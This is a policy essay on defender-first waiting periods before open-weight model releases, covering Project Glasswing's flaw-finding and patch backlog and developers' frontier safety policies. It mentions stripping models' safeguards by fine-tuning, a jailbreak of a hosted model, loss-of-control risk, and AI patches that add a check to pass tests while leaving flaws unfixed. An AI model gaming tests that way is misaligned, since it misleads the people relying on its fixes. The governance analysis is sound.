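Even then, a worse model isn't necessarily more dangerous. Qi assumes that harm falls as quality rises, reaching zero for a perfect model. That assumption is reasonable for a model that gives unreliable medical advice. It fits poorly for open weights that might help someone make a weapon, because a more capable model can do more harm once a user has removed its safeguards.

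Qi would rather require a model to meet a minimum standard before release, which resembles a wait that ends when protections are in place. A company gains nothing from announcing a model early if the model still has to meet the standard. Qi acknowledges that a standard nobody can define precisely may become a delay in practice, citing the European Union's slow progress on technical standards for AI.

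### Starting the clock at public release

A current dispute over recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors, shows how much the starting date matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the law should limit the speed of this process. Among other measures, he proposes a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During that period, a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve future ones.

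Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Its pledge counts the days from the end of training (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*), so Anthropic could complete the wait before anyone outside the company had used the model.

Patel would count only days when the public can use the model. Under his proposal, no company could use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, describes this as a 60-day clock, but Patel proposes 90 days, and 60 is the lower end of Amodei's range.

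Patel expects companies to hold back their best models for longer as AI research speeds up. A public release takes work on safeguards, legal questions and customer features, none of which helps a company build its next model. Patel would let companies take the time they need to make a model safe for the public. But if a company doesn't trust its model with the public, Patel argues, it has even less reason to trust it with building a more powerful one. Starting the waiting period at public release gives the company a reason to finish the safety work, because delaying the release also delays its own use of the model for research.

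A wait before each model is used in AI research accumulates across generations, unlike a wait before open release. If each generation must wait 90 days before it is used to build the next, the fourth could arrive up to 270 days late, because three waits come before it. If a developer only delays releasing each generation's weights by 90 days, it can build the next generation in the meantime, so the fourth set of weights is still only 90 days late. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60–90 day wait before each use in research would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. This is much less than the sum of the waits because research continues with older models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic postponed the initial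 training of its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, a single six-week postponement delays full automation by two or three days. None of these estimates applies to the length of a wait before open release.

Patel's argument about the starting date does carry over. If the clock for an open release starts when training ends, a developer can let it run out in private, then launch the hosted model and release the weights on the same day. If it starts at hosted access, outsiders have the whole period to test the model and prepare for it. But this gives the developer an incentive to launch the hosted service too early, since that brings the open release closer. A regulator could reduce that incentive by requiring basic safety tests before the clock starts.

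AdamYedidia supports Patel's amendment but doubts that a trouble-free public period would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use for building its successor. There is more reason for doubt with open weights, because ninety trouble-free days on a hosted service may mean that the model is harmless or that the developer's filters and account bans worked. An open release removes those controls, so a trouble-free hosted period can't replace tests of the model with its safeguards removed.

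## What must be done during the wait

During a waiting period, the developer first has to learn what the model makes possible, because that determines which defenders need early access. Those defenders then repair or shield whatever is exposed, while the developer watches how people try to misuse the hosted version. The decision about releasing the weights depends on the results of all these steps.

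Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, left a detailed public record of the early steps. Anthropic never planned to publish the weights, so Glasswing tests what defenders can do during a waiting period, but not what happens when an open release ends it.

### Finding what the model enables

Testers also have to try the model on real software, because software makers can't learn from a benchmark score what to repair. Anthropic did this for several weeks before the launch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. The model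 also combined several flaws in Linux to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of a machine. The Linux result is especially useful for planning a delay, because defenders can see a complete attack and which steps they could block.

The model's own severity ratings are less useful. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Defenders who followed Claude's ratings could spend much of a short wait on minor problems.

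This step is complete when outside testers have reproduced the worst attacks and the maintainers of the affected software have confirmed the attacks' severity. If the developer intends to publish the weights, the testers also need a copy of the model that has been trained not to refuse requests.

### Choosing who gets early access

Anthropic launched Glasswing with eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. They used the model as a hosted service and never held the weights. A developer preparing an open release can also host the model for its partners, so that a careless partner can't leak the weights early.

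Starting with large software companies makes some sense, since one repair by Microsoft protects all the customers who install it. But *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, objects that early access went to companies "already large enough to be in the room". ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks petitioning Anthropic for access. Commey also values a variety of defenders, because additional maintainers can cover software, languages and jurisdictions that more copies of the same defensive routine would miss.

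A developer could decide who gets access first by taking the list of exposed software and identifying the people who can repair it. A volunteer who maintains a widely used library would then get access before a bank that only uses it. That volunteer may need money and help more than access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Credits can pay for finding flaws and drafting repairs, but they don't give volunteers more time.

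Before finishing this step, the developer should be able to name someone responsible for repairing each critical product on the list and confirm that this person has access to the model or full reports of its findings. Publishing the selection criteria would let defenders who were left out challenge the decision. In October, Anthropic moved to three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for. It has also suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run projects like Glasswing.

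### Repairing what the model finds

By 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic's May 2026 update on *Project Glasswing* says Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Outsiders cannot easily count most partners' repairs to their own products, but Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard for the open-source software it scans with Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

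| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The reported findings include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, without the outside firms' review, so some may be false alarms.

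VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, gives a harsher assessment, based on Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers; by that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they had received. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity calculates that Anthropic added 11,813 findings between early September and November but marked only 15 more as fixed. Over the same period, the number marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670.

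Garrity argues that Anthropic is passing the work of checking its findings to the volunteers it promised to help. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were low in severity.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against the dashboard and found it partly justified. The figure of 217 includes only findings marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products.

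The choice of count changes the apparent speed of repair even more. The dashboard's total was 421 in Garrity's September post, so the number of patched flaws rose by 208 in the two months when the ledger gained 15. Even at the faster rate, maintainers would need more than three years to work through the 4,458 remaining reports. This projection is rough, because some reports will turn out to be false and more than half had gone out since early September. But VulnCheck is right that flaws have been found much faster than they have been fixed, and Anthropic agrees that human review limits the pace. By May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

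That month, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. So early on, the average could include only flaws that already had patches, and only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported had one. Repairs went faster when organisations owned the code. Business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, generally available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Being able to change their own software mattered more for these customers than having the strongest model.

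AI can help write patches, but engineers are still needed. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious and complex flaws. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without breaking something else. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Six difficult cases can't show how well models handle routine bugs, but flaws like these are the ones defenders most need to fix before a dangerous model is released.

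Users then have to install the patches. By convention, researchers publish a flaw's details 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes sooner. Suppose a waiting period lasts 90 days and defenders find a flaw on day 60. If the maintainer takes two weeks to patch it, the average Anthropic reported, users have only 16 days to update before the model's weights become public. To give users the usual 45 days, defenders would have to find the flaw by about day 31, or earlier if the patch takes longer than average.

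Whether this step is complete should be judged by the share of exposed systems that run the repaired version or have some other tested protection, because the number of flaws found, or even of patches released, can rise while most users remain exposed.

### When word leaks before the fixes spread

News of a flaw can leak before its maintainer finishes the fix or before users install the fix, and defenders then lose their head start. A leak is harder to contain when the people who would respond to it are already busy.

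They were busy during Black October, when the critical vulnerabilities disclosed included PHP2Shell, in the programming language PHP, and others in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that cyber first responders were showing strain. On 30 October, Lambert thought the chaos had so far affected only people running large digital products, but that this could change.

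Anyone running a defender-first window should therefore plan for a leak. An unpatched flaw becomes harder to keep secret as more people learn of it, and early access to a strong model reveals thousands of such flaws. Defenders outside the programme may also be the last to hear. The plan should say who can release an unfinished repair, who will warn the public, and which services can be restricted until people install the patch. Anthropic's disclosure policy allows it to shorten the usual wait between patch and disclosure if the details are already public, and to lengthen it if the patch is unusually hard to deploy.

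### Gold Eagle and the repair backlog

In July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, under an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse would reduce duplicated scanning and tell defenders which flaws to repair first. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the government runs the main platform, VINCE, with Carnegie Mellon University, and anyone can report a flaw there. Gold Eagle checks reports, combines duplicates and passes confirmed flaws to the people who can fix them, with a strong focus on open-source software.

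This could relieve part of the backlog that Glasswing exposed. A maintainer would get one checked report instead of several versions of the same one, and researchers could avoid repeating each other's scans. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) explains that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates the work. It doesn't order companies to make repairs or, by itself, give volunteer projects more engineers.

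Companies also choose whether to take part. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a legal briefing from September, advised them to check their liability protection, because the law that provided much of it was due to expire at the end of that month. Industry had already set up similar programmes, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites, so the clearinghouse could add another queue if the programmes don't share their records. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

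A clearinghouse could also keep the count of repairs during a waiting period. Anthropic both runs Glasswing and reports its results, and the dispute over the figures 217 and 629 shows how much the count depends on definitions. An outside body could define "fixed" before the wait begins and apply that definition throughout.

### Watching misuse in closed deployment

While defenders work on repairs, the developer can offer the model to the public as a hosted service and study attempts to abuse it. Glasswing provided little evidence about such attempts, because Anthropic had chosen the users. Anthropic instead planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model before making models like Mythos generally available. In June it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards. The government order that took it offline came three days later and cited a claimed jailbreak, a way around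 those safeguards.

Anthropic made general access depend on stronger safeguards, not on whether maintainers had finished their repairs. This is reasonable for a hosted model, but it would be a poor condition for publishing weights, because users could remove the safeguards.

For an open release, the most useful records show what people were trying to do. If several users try to combine the model with a particular hacking tool, testers can repeat the attempt on a copy without safeguards to see whether it would have worked. Commey recommends separate measures of how well safeguards deter misuse and how much they obstruct legitimate work. A count of refusals combines the two, since a blocked user might be a criminal or, as at Hugging Face, someone responding to an attack.

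The developer should also look for attacks outside its own service. VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery was credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Garrity takes this as evidence against the more alarming claims about Mythos Preview. It may be, but the count could also be low because defenders repaired the flaws before criminals discovered them.

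This step can end after a set period of public hosted use, once an outside reviewer has examined the serious misuse attempts and testers have repeated them without the safeguards. If they find a danger that the first round of tests missed, the developer has to go back to the start and identify who is exposed to it.

### Defences that take years

A software maker can often write a patch in days or weeks, while many biological defences take years to develop. A ninety-day wait that suits software patching is far too short for most work on biological defences.

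The evidence needed before release also differs for a model that gives serious help with a biological weapon. There are no patched machines to count, so a reviewer would have to check preparations such as DNA screening, stocks of protective equipment and vaccine capacity. A set date should trigger a review of these defences, and the weights should stay private unless the reviewer finds the defences adequate. Releasing the model automatically, on the same schedule as a hacking model, would mean publishing it while most of the protective work was unfinished.

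### Exit conditions

A developer should write down its exit conditions before the wait starts, when it doesn't yet know which results would be inconvenient. For a model with dangerous hacking skills, they might look like this:

| Step | Evidence needed to close it | What to do if it is missing on the end date |
|---|---|---|
| Find what the model enables | Outside testers have reproduced the worst attacks with the model's refusals removed | Withhold the weights until the tests are complete |
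| Choose early defenders | Each critical product has a named person responsible for repairs, with access to the model or its findings | Add the missing defenders and give them time to work |
| Fix or protect | At least 90% of the systems on an agreed critical list have the patch or another tested protection | Extend the wait if the share is still rising |
| Watch misuse | An outside reviewer has checked serious attempts, and testers have repeated them without safeguards | Continue closed deployment and finish the review |
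| Decide whether to publish | The decision-maker has published the results, the remaining risks and the reasons for release | Keep the weights private until it does |

The 90% is an example, set below 100% so that one neglected product can't block the release. A regulator might demand more for hospitals than for online shops. A condition covering every flaw the model can find would be unworkable, because a better model or a longer search will always find more.

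A model should not be released while evidence about its dangers is missing, because open release can't be undone and nobody yet knows how dangerous the model is. Deciding whether to delay release for unfinished repairs takes more judgement. Vulnerability disclosure offers a useful precedent. VulnCheck notes that Anthropic's disclosure policy combines a 90-day limit with 14-day extensions. A waiting period could also have short extensions, each with a stated reason and a list of repairs to complete in that time.

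If the repairs have stalled, another extension will probably achieve little. The developer then has to decide whether to keep the model as a hosted service indefinitely or publish it while some systems are still vulnerable. Keeping it hosted is easier to justify when those systems run hospitals or power grids and no comparable open model exists. If a comparable open model does exist, defenders need an immediate warning whether or not this developer publishes.

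Glasswing shows that even a modest repair condition could be hard to meet. By late May, maintainers had patched about 14% of the serious flaws reported, and by November about 12% of all reported flaws. If Anthropic had promised to publish Mythos Preview's weights once maintainers had patched 90% of the flaws it reported, it would still have been waiting when GLM-5.3 made similar abilities public. Requiring patches only for a short list of the most dangerous flaws in the most widely used software would have given defenders a better chance of finishing before then.

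## Developers' written conditions for withholding weights

Several large developers have written policies, usually called frontier safety policies, that state what must happen before they release a dangerous model. Zhang describes them as nested if-then commitments, in which a company takes precautions it chose in advance if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and listed nine with conditions for halting a deployment.

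Publishing weights is a kind of deployment, so a promise not to deploy a dangerous model should cover it. But companies usually promise to withhold such a model only until their safeguards are good enough. For open weights, that promise could ban publishing a dangerous model or restrict almost nothing, depending on whether the company counts safeguards that users can remove.

### Meta

Meta's February 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Its main standard was whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. It prescribed "Do not release" for high-risk models and "Stop", which meant halting development, for critical-risk ones.

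Meta dropped both measures in April 2026, when it published version 2 as the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations", and "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations". Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version "more rigorous", which is true of the threshold for high risk. A model now counts as high-risk if it could "substantially contribute" to an attack, meaning that it would be a material factor, so more models should qualify. But Meta can now release a high-risk model once it judges that its precautions have reduced the risk to moderate.

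Version 2 added a third risk, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct a system or shut it down. It applies to models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, about nine times the estimate for Inkling, and to smaller models likely to be unusually capable in a risk area.

The cybersecurity threshold is the most concrete. Meta gives the model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If it solves at least 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and won't deploy it until harder tests are complete. The model keeps that rating if, for example, it carries out a whole attack on a realistic corporate network without setting off an alert, or produces a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software. The web page that Epoch AI's researchers built with GLM-5.3 to steal files from Firefox users might qualify as such an exploit, depending on how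 much damage Meta thought it could do.

Meta also made some promises specifically about weights:

- Before it publishes a model's weights, it will train the model further on dangerous skills to estimate the most it could do.
- It will test its safeguards against attackers who can retrain the model.
- It will update its published safety report when a model moves from closed deployment to open release.

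If Meta applied the second promise strictly, few safeguards would satisfy it, and for open weights "Deploy with mitigations" would have much the same effect as the old "Do not release".

Meta's example for biology can be read more loosely because it doesn't specify whether an open model must reach the required scores before or after retraining. To be acceptable, a model that has crossed the threshold must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the questions in BioTIER, a test of help with biological weapons, and at least 40% when testers use typical methods to get around its safeguards. A model that scores 85% and 45% would pass as a hosted service, but if someone downloaded it and trained away its refusals, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss, both scores could fall close to zero. Meta calls the 80% and 40% minimums illustrative and may set higher ones for riskier kinds of deployment.

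Meta makes the decision internally. Its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level. One passage of Meta's written conditions allows either of them to approve deployment, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Meta consults outside experts when it considers this appropriate, but they have no vote. The board provides oversight.

The same two officials confirm changes to the framework. Meta promises to update it at least every twelve months, or sooner if Meta has reason to think the framework is inadequate or that the company isn't following it. It also promises to justify each change in a published log. The log for April 2026 records that Meta dropped "Do not release" but contains no explanation.

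Six months later, the framework had another new name, the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Meta announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that Muse Spark Open had met the framework's release thresholds. Checking that decision requires the thresholds that applied on 15 October, which may differ from April's.

### OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. To reach the High threshold for biology, a model must give novices meaningful help compared with a fixed baseline, which METR quotes as "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". A model reaches the higher level, Critical, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can engineer and make a biological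 threat without human help once connected to laboratory equipment.

OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. Its earlier promise was easier to check. OpenAI (2024) told the NTIA that it wouldn't deploy a High or Critical model unless its precautions lowered the risk to "Medium" or lower, and that it wouldn't even train a Critical model without those precautions.

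*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse. The critic was less worried about biological and cyber misuse of models behind an API, partly because OpenAI can withdraw a model that people are clearly abusing. It can't withdraw published weights, so vague wording matters more when it releases them.

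In its 2024 comment to the NTIA on open weights, OpenAI wrote that testing should cover the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify a model, including fine-tuning. It also accepted that the developer of an open model may be unable to rely on safeguards outside the model, such as filters.

OpenAI thought that if a future model posed severe risks, the way to make an open release safer might be to strengthen defenses outside the model. The developer could warn infrastructure operators or limit the model to an API for a while, giving people "both time and motivation" to prepare. OpenAI compared this to the temporary secrecy that security researchers observe while software makers fix a flaw. This is a clear argument for a waiting period, from a company that might have to observe one. But OpenAI wrote only that the developer "may" have this role, and did not say how long the wait should last.

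OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are adequate. The group advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on who is responsible for managing risk and how the company approves updates. OpenAI (2026) introduced it in May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation.

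The wording may soon change again. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. The company had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It said it would "evolve" the framework to cover training and deployment together. A revision could add a rule for open weights or loosen the existing promise.

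### Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI

The table uses METR's December 2025 comparison. The last two columns show whether METR found conditions for halting a model's deployment or development.

| Developer | Main risks covered | Threshold | Halts deployment | Halts development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | "Critical Capability Levels" for each risk | Yes | Yes |
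| Amazon | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Abilities that could cause severe risks to public safety | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Four levels, from low to critical | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | No capability threshold | No | Yes |
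| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | Scores on benchmarks | Yes | No |

METR found that all twelve policies, including these five, have some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Both criteria are easy to meet, since a company can review itself and publish a new version.

Google defines its critical levels as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". This definition fits Gemma, the family of models whose weights Google publishes, because users can remove any precautions Google trains into them. Google's promise is written for all its frontier models and doesn't specify whether any precaution still counts once a model's weights are public, so Google would have to decide this if a Gemma model reached a critical level.

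Microsoft bases its risk levels on the skill of the person a model helps. A model is high-risk if it gives meaningful help to an expert developing a new weapon, or to someone with moderate skill developing a known one. It is critical-risk if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to make and use a known weapon. This distinction is useful for open releases, which mainly add to the abilities of people who have no substitute for the model. But Microsoft keeps its thresholds qualitative to allow flexibility, so two reviewers could rate the same model differently.

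Amazon promises to apply "appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses a threshold. This wording is so loose that an outsider would struggle to show that Amazon had broken its promise. xAI relies more on numbers, but describes its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize".

Nvidia's approach is the least suited to open weights because it sorts models into risk categories partly by their intended use, and anyone who downloads a model can use it for something else. Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, but METR doesn't list Nvidia among the companies with conditions for halting deployment.

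### Mistral and the Chinese developers

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The original signatories included Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, and the French developer Mistral. Signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep the risk below them.

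The promise covers every kind of deployment, but each company sets its own thresholds. Outsiders cannot tell when the promise applies until the company publishes those thresholds. Nineteen months after the summit, neither Mistral nor Z.ai was on METR's list of companies with published policies.

Z.ai has since filled much of the gap with the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, described earlier. The framework has one of the clearest conditions written specifically for weights, because it combines a worst-case fine-tuning test with a red zone in which release stops. The developer still makes the overall judgement and can move a model out of the red zone after a new evaluation.

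The coloured zones resemble those in a framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. Its "yellow line" gives early warning of a danger, and its "red line" marks risk that a developer shouldn't accept. The framework is a template for developers' own policies and binds only companies that adopt it.

China's AI industry alliance organised a pledge called the AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the seventeen original signatories, which promised to create safety teams, test their models for dangers, protect data and be more open about their safety work. The commitments don't set a level of danger at which a company must keep a model's weights private.

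METR's list includes no policy from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. Such policies may still exist, since a developer can publish one after the list came out, as Z.ai did. But a regulator shouldn't treat a signature on the industry pledge as a condition for withholding weights. A developer with no written condition may still take precautions. Moonshot, for example, reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before publishing the weights. Without a stated threshold, though, outsiders can't tell whether Moonshot would ever refuse to publish a model.

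### How firmly the promises bind

The verb in each promise matters as much as the threshold. A company that says it "will not" release a dangerous model has ruled out that release, while one that says it "will consider" a precaution can keep its promise by discussing the precaution, even if it then decides against it.

| Developer | Promise | Applies to | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | Do not release a high-risk model | All releases | Will not |
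| Meta, April 2026 | Deploy a high-risk model only after reducing the risk to moderate | All deployment | Will not, unless |
| Meta, April 2026 | Train a model on dangerous skills to find its limits | Weights, and services that let customers fine-tune | Will |
| Meta, April 2026 | Give defenders access that others don't have | All deployment of models with strong hacking skills | Will consider |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Do not deploy a High model until the risk is sufficiently minimized | All deployment | Will not, until |
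| OpenAI, 2024 | Warn infrastructure operators before wide release | All releases | May |
| Z.ai, 2026 | Stop the release of a model in the red zone | All releases, with lower limits for weights | Will not, until re-evaluated |

Most of the commitments that developers have written specifically for open weights concern testing, while their firmest commitments generally cover all deployment. Meta, for instance, commits to testing how dangerous a model could become after retraining, but it acts on the result using the same rule it applies to hosted models.

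Meta's promise about defenders is the closest of these to a defender-first window. For a model that reaches its threshold for hacking, Meta will study how much the ability would help attackers and defenders. It will also "consider" giving early or special access to large software providers and widely used open-source projects, but that wording does not require Meta to wait until they have repaired anything.

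Zhang finds a similar gap in government policy. Public bodies in Britain and America recognise restricting open release as one of the strongest safeguards, but no clear procedure exists for deciding when to use it. Zhang also warns that nobody has really tested whether companies will keep these commitments under pressure.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework contains the most explicit exception for competition. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, as AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) limits this exception. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its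 own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Those limits are more useful for a hosted model, because OpenAI could tighten its filters again if it found that it had overestimated a rival. The public acknowledgement wouldn't help outsiders object unless OpenAI made it well before the release, and the company didn't promise a set amount of notice.

Meta's 2025 standard contained a less obvious exception. A model had to "uniquely enable" an attack to reach the critical level, so Meta's model would no longer meet that test once a rival published one that could help just as much. This made a separate clause about competitors unnecessary. Version 2 dropped the standard for high-risk models but kept it as one route to the critical level.

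Rivals' releases can also affect how Meta's newer threshold applies, because they can change the results of its experiments. In these experiments, which Meta calls uplift studies, one group attempts a dangerous task with the new model and a control group attempts it with only existing resources. Meta counts "existing AI models" among those resources, so any strong open release can improve the control group's results and make the next model look safer.

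Suppose novices complete 30% of a weapons-planning exercise with no generative AI, 55% with the best open model and 60% with a new one. The new model adds 30 percentage points compared with no generative AI, but only five compared with the best open model. A company could withhold the same model based on the first comparison and publish it based on the second.

Some developers prevent the ratchet described earlier by fixing the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Google measures help with weapons of mass destruction against a world without generative AI. For its main cyberattack scenarios, Meta uses what is possible without advanced AI. But under OpenAI's exception, another company's release can still weaken the safeguards that a model's risk rating requires, even though it can't lower the rating itself.

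Meta may also have used an unwritten comparison. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta wanted to ensure open versions of its new models didn't "add new levels of safety risk". That sounds like a marginal-risk rule, but Axios didn't specify what Meta would compare the models with, and outsiders can't check an unpublished condition.

### A model clause

A developer could combine the better parts of these texts in one short condition. This version covers biological weapons, and its numbers are examples. A clause about hacking would need a different threshold and would suit a shorter wait.

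> The company will not publish a model's weights if novices using the model score at least 20 percentage points higher on a named test of biological weapons planning than novices using no generative AI. An outside laboratory will test the exact weights intended for release, after removing the model's refusals and training it further on the relevant skills. The company will publish the list of training methods before testing begins. A panel with a majority of outside members will decide whether the model is below the threshold and publish its reasons. Without a decision, the weights stay private. The company will announce the panel's decision at least 60 days before publishing the weights. It will give at least 90 days' notice before weakening this clause, and no change will apply to a model whose testing has already begun. The panel will review the clause every twelve months, and the clause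 will remain in force if the panel misses a review. The panel may hold the review early if a rival releases a model, but the rival's release does not lift the condition.

In the earlier example, the new model would stay private because its result was 30 points higher than the result with no AI. The company could object that people already have an open model nearly as good, and ask for an early review. The panel might agree that withholding the new model would protect few people. Even then, only the panel could make an exception, and it would first have to explain its reasoning publicly and wait out the notice period.

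Parts of the clause already exist in companies' policies:

| Part of the clause | Texts that come closest | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | OpenAI's 2021 baseline, Google's baseline without generative AI, Meta's hacking scores | OpenAI's wording for biology has no number, and Meta's hacking scores don't cover biology |
| Test | Meta's further training on dangerous skills, Z.ai's worst-case test | An outside laboratory in charge and a fixed list of training methods |
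| Decision-maker | Meta's named officials, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | A decision by people outside the company |
| Notice | OpenAI's 2024 suggestion to warn infrastructure operators, Meta's published safety reports | A firm promise with a number of days |
| Review date | Meta's update at least every twelve months | Protection for models already under review |

A company could easily adopt the threshold and the review date. Letting outsiders decide would be a bigger step, because they could block a product that had been very expensive to train. A company that kept the decision for itself could still let the outside laboratory publish its results before deciding. Outsiders would then at least know whether the company had released a model above its own threshold.

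The ban on changing the rules during a test would be the least burdensome. Meta has already shown why it is useful, because a model that began development under "Do not release" could have finished it under "Deploy with mitigations".

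## How open-weight developers have acted on their most capable models

No developer is publicly known to have permanently withheld a model's weights because the model crossed the developer's own risk threshold. Several developers have delayed an open release, but they released those models within weeks or months. Others have kept their best models closed, usually for commercial reasons.

| Model | What the developer held back | Reason it gave | Its own threshold | What followed |
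|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Weights, June to August 2025 | Unfinished research, then safety testing | Tested and not reached | Open release on 5 August 2025 |
| Alibaba's top Qwen models | Weights, up to Qwen3.7-Max | Paid access to the best models | None known | A promise in August 2026 to publish Qwen3.8-Max |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 | Weights, from 5 August 2026 | Safety and competition | Satisfied, according to Meta | Muse Spark Open on 15 October |
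| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Weights, 14 to 28 August 2026 | Hacking ability | None announced | Open release on the planned date |
| Meta's Muse Wonder | Weights, from 12 October 2026 | None known | None known | No known open release |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weights, 24 October to 4 November 2026, and some skill at writing exploits | None known for the delay | None known | Open release |

### OpenAI's postponements in 2025

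OpenAI had hoped to release gpt-oss, its first open language model since GPT-2, in early summer 2025. On 10 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it until later in the summer. He attributed the delay to unexpected and impressive work by the research team that needed more time, not to any danger from the model.

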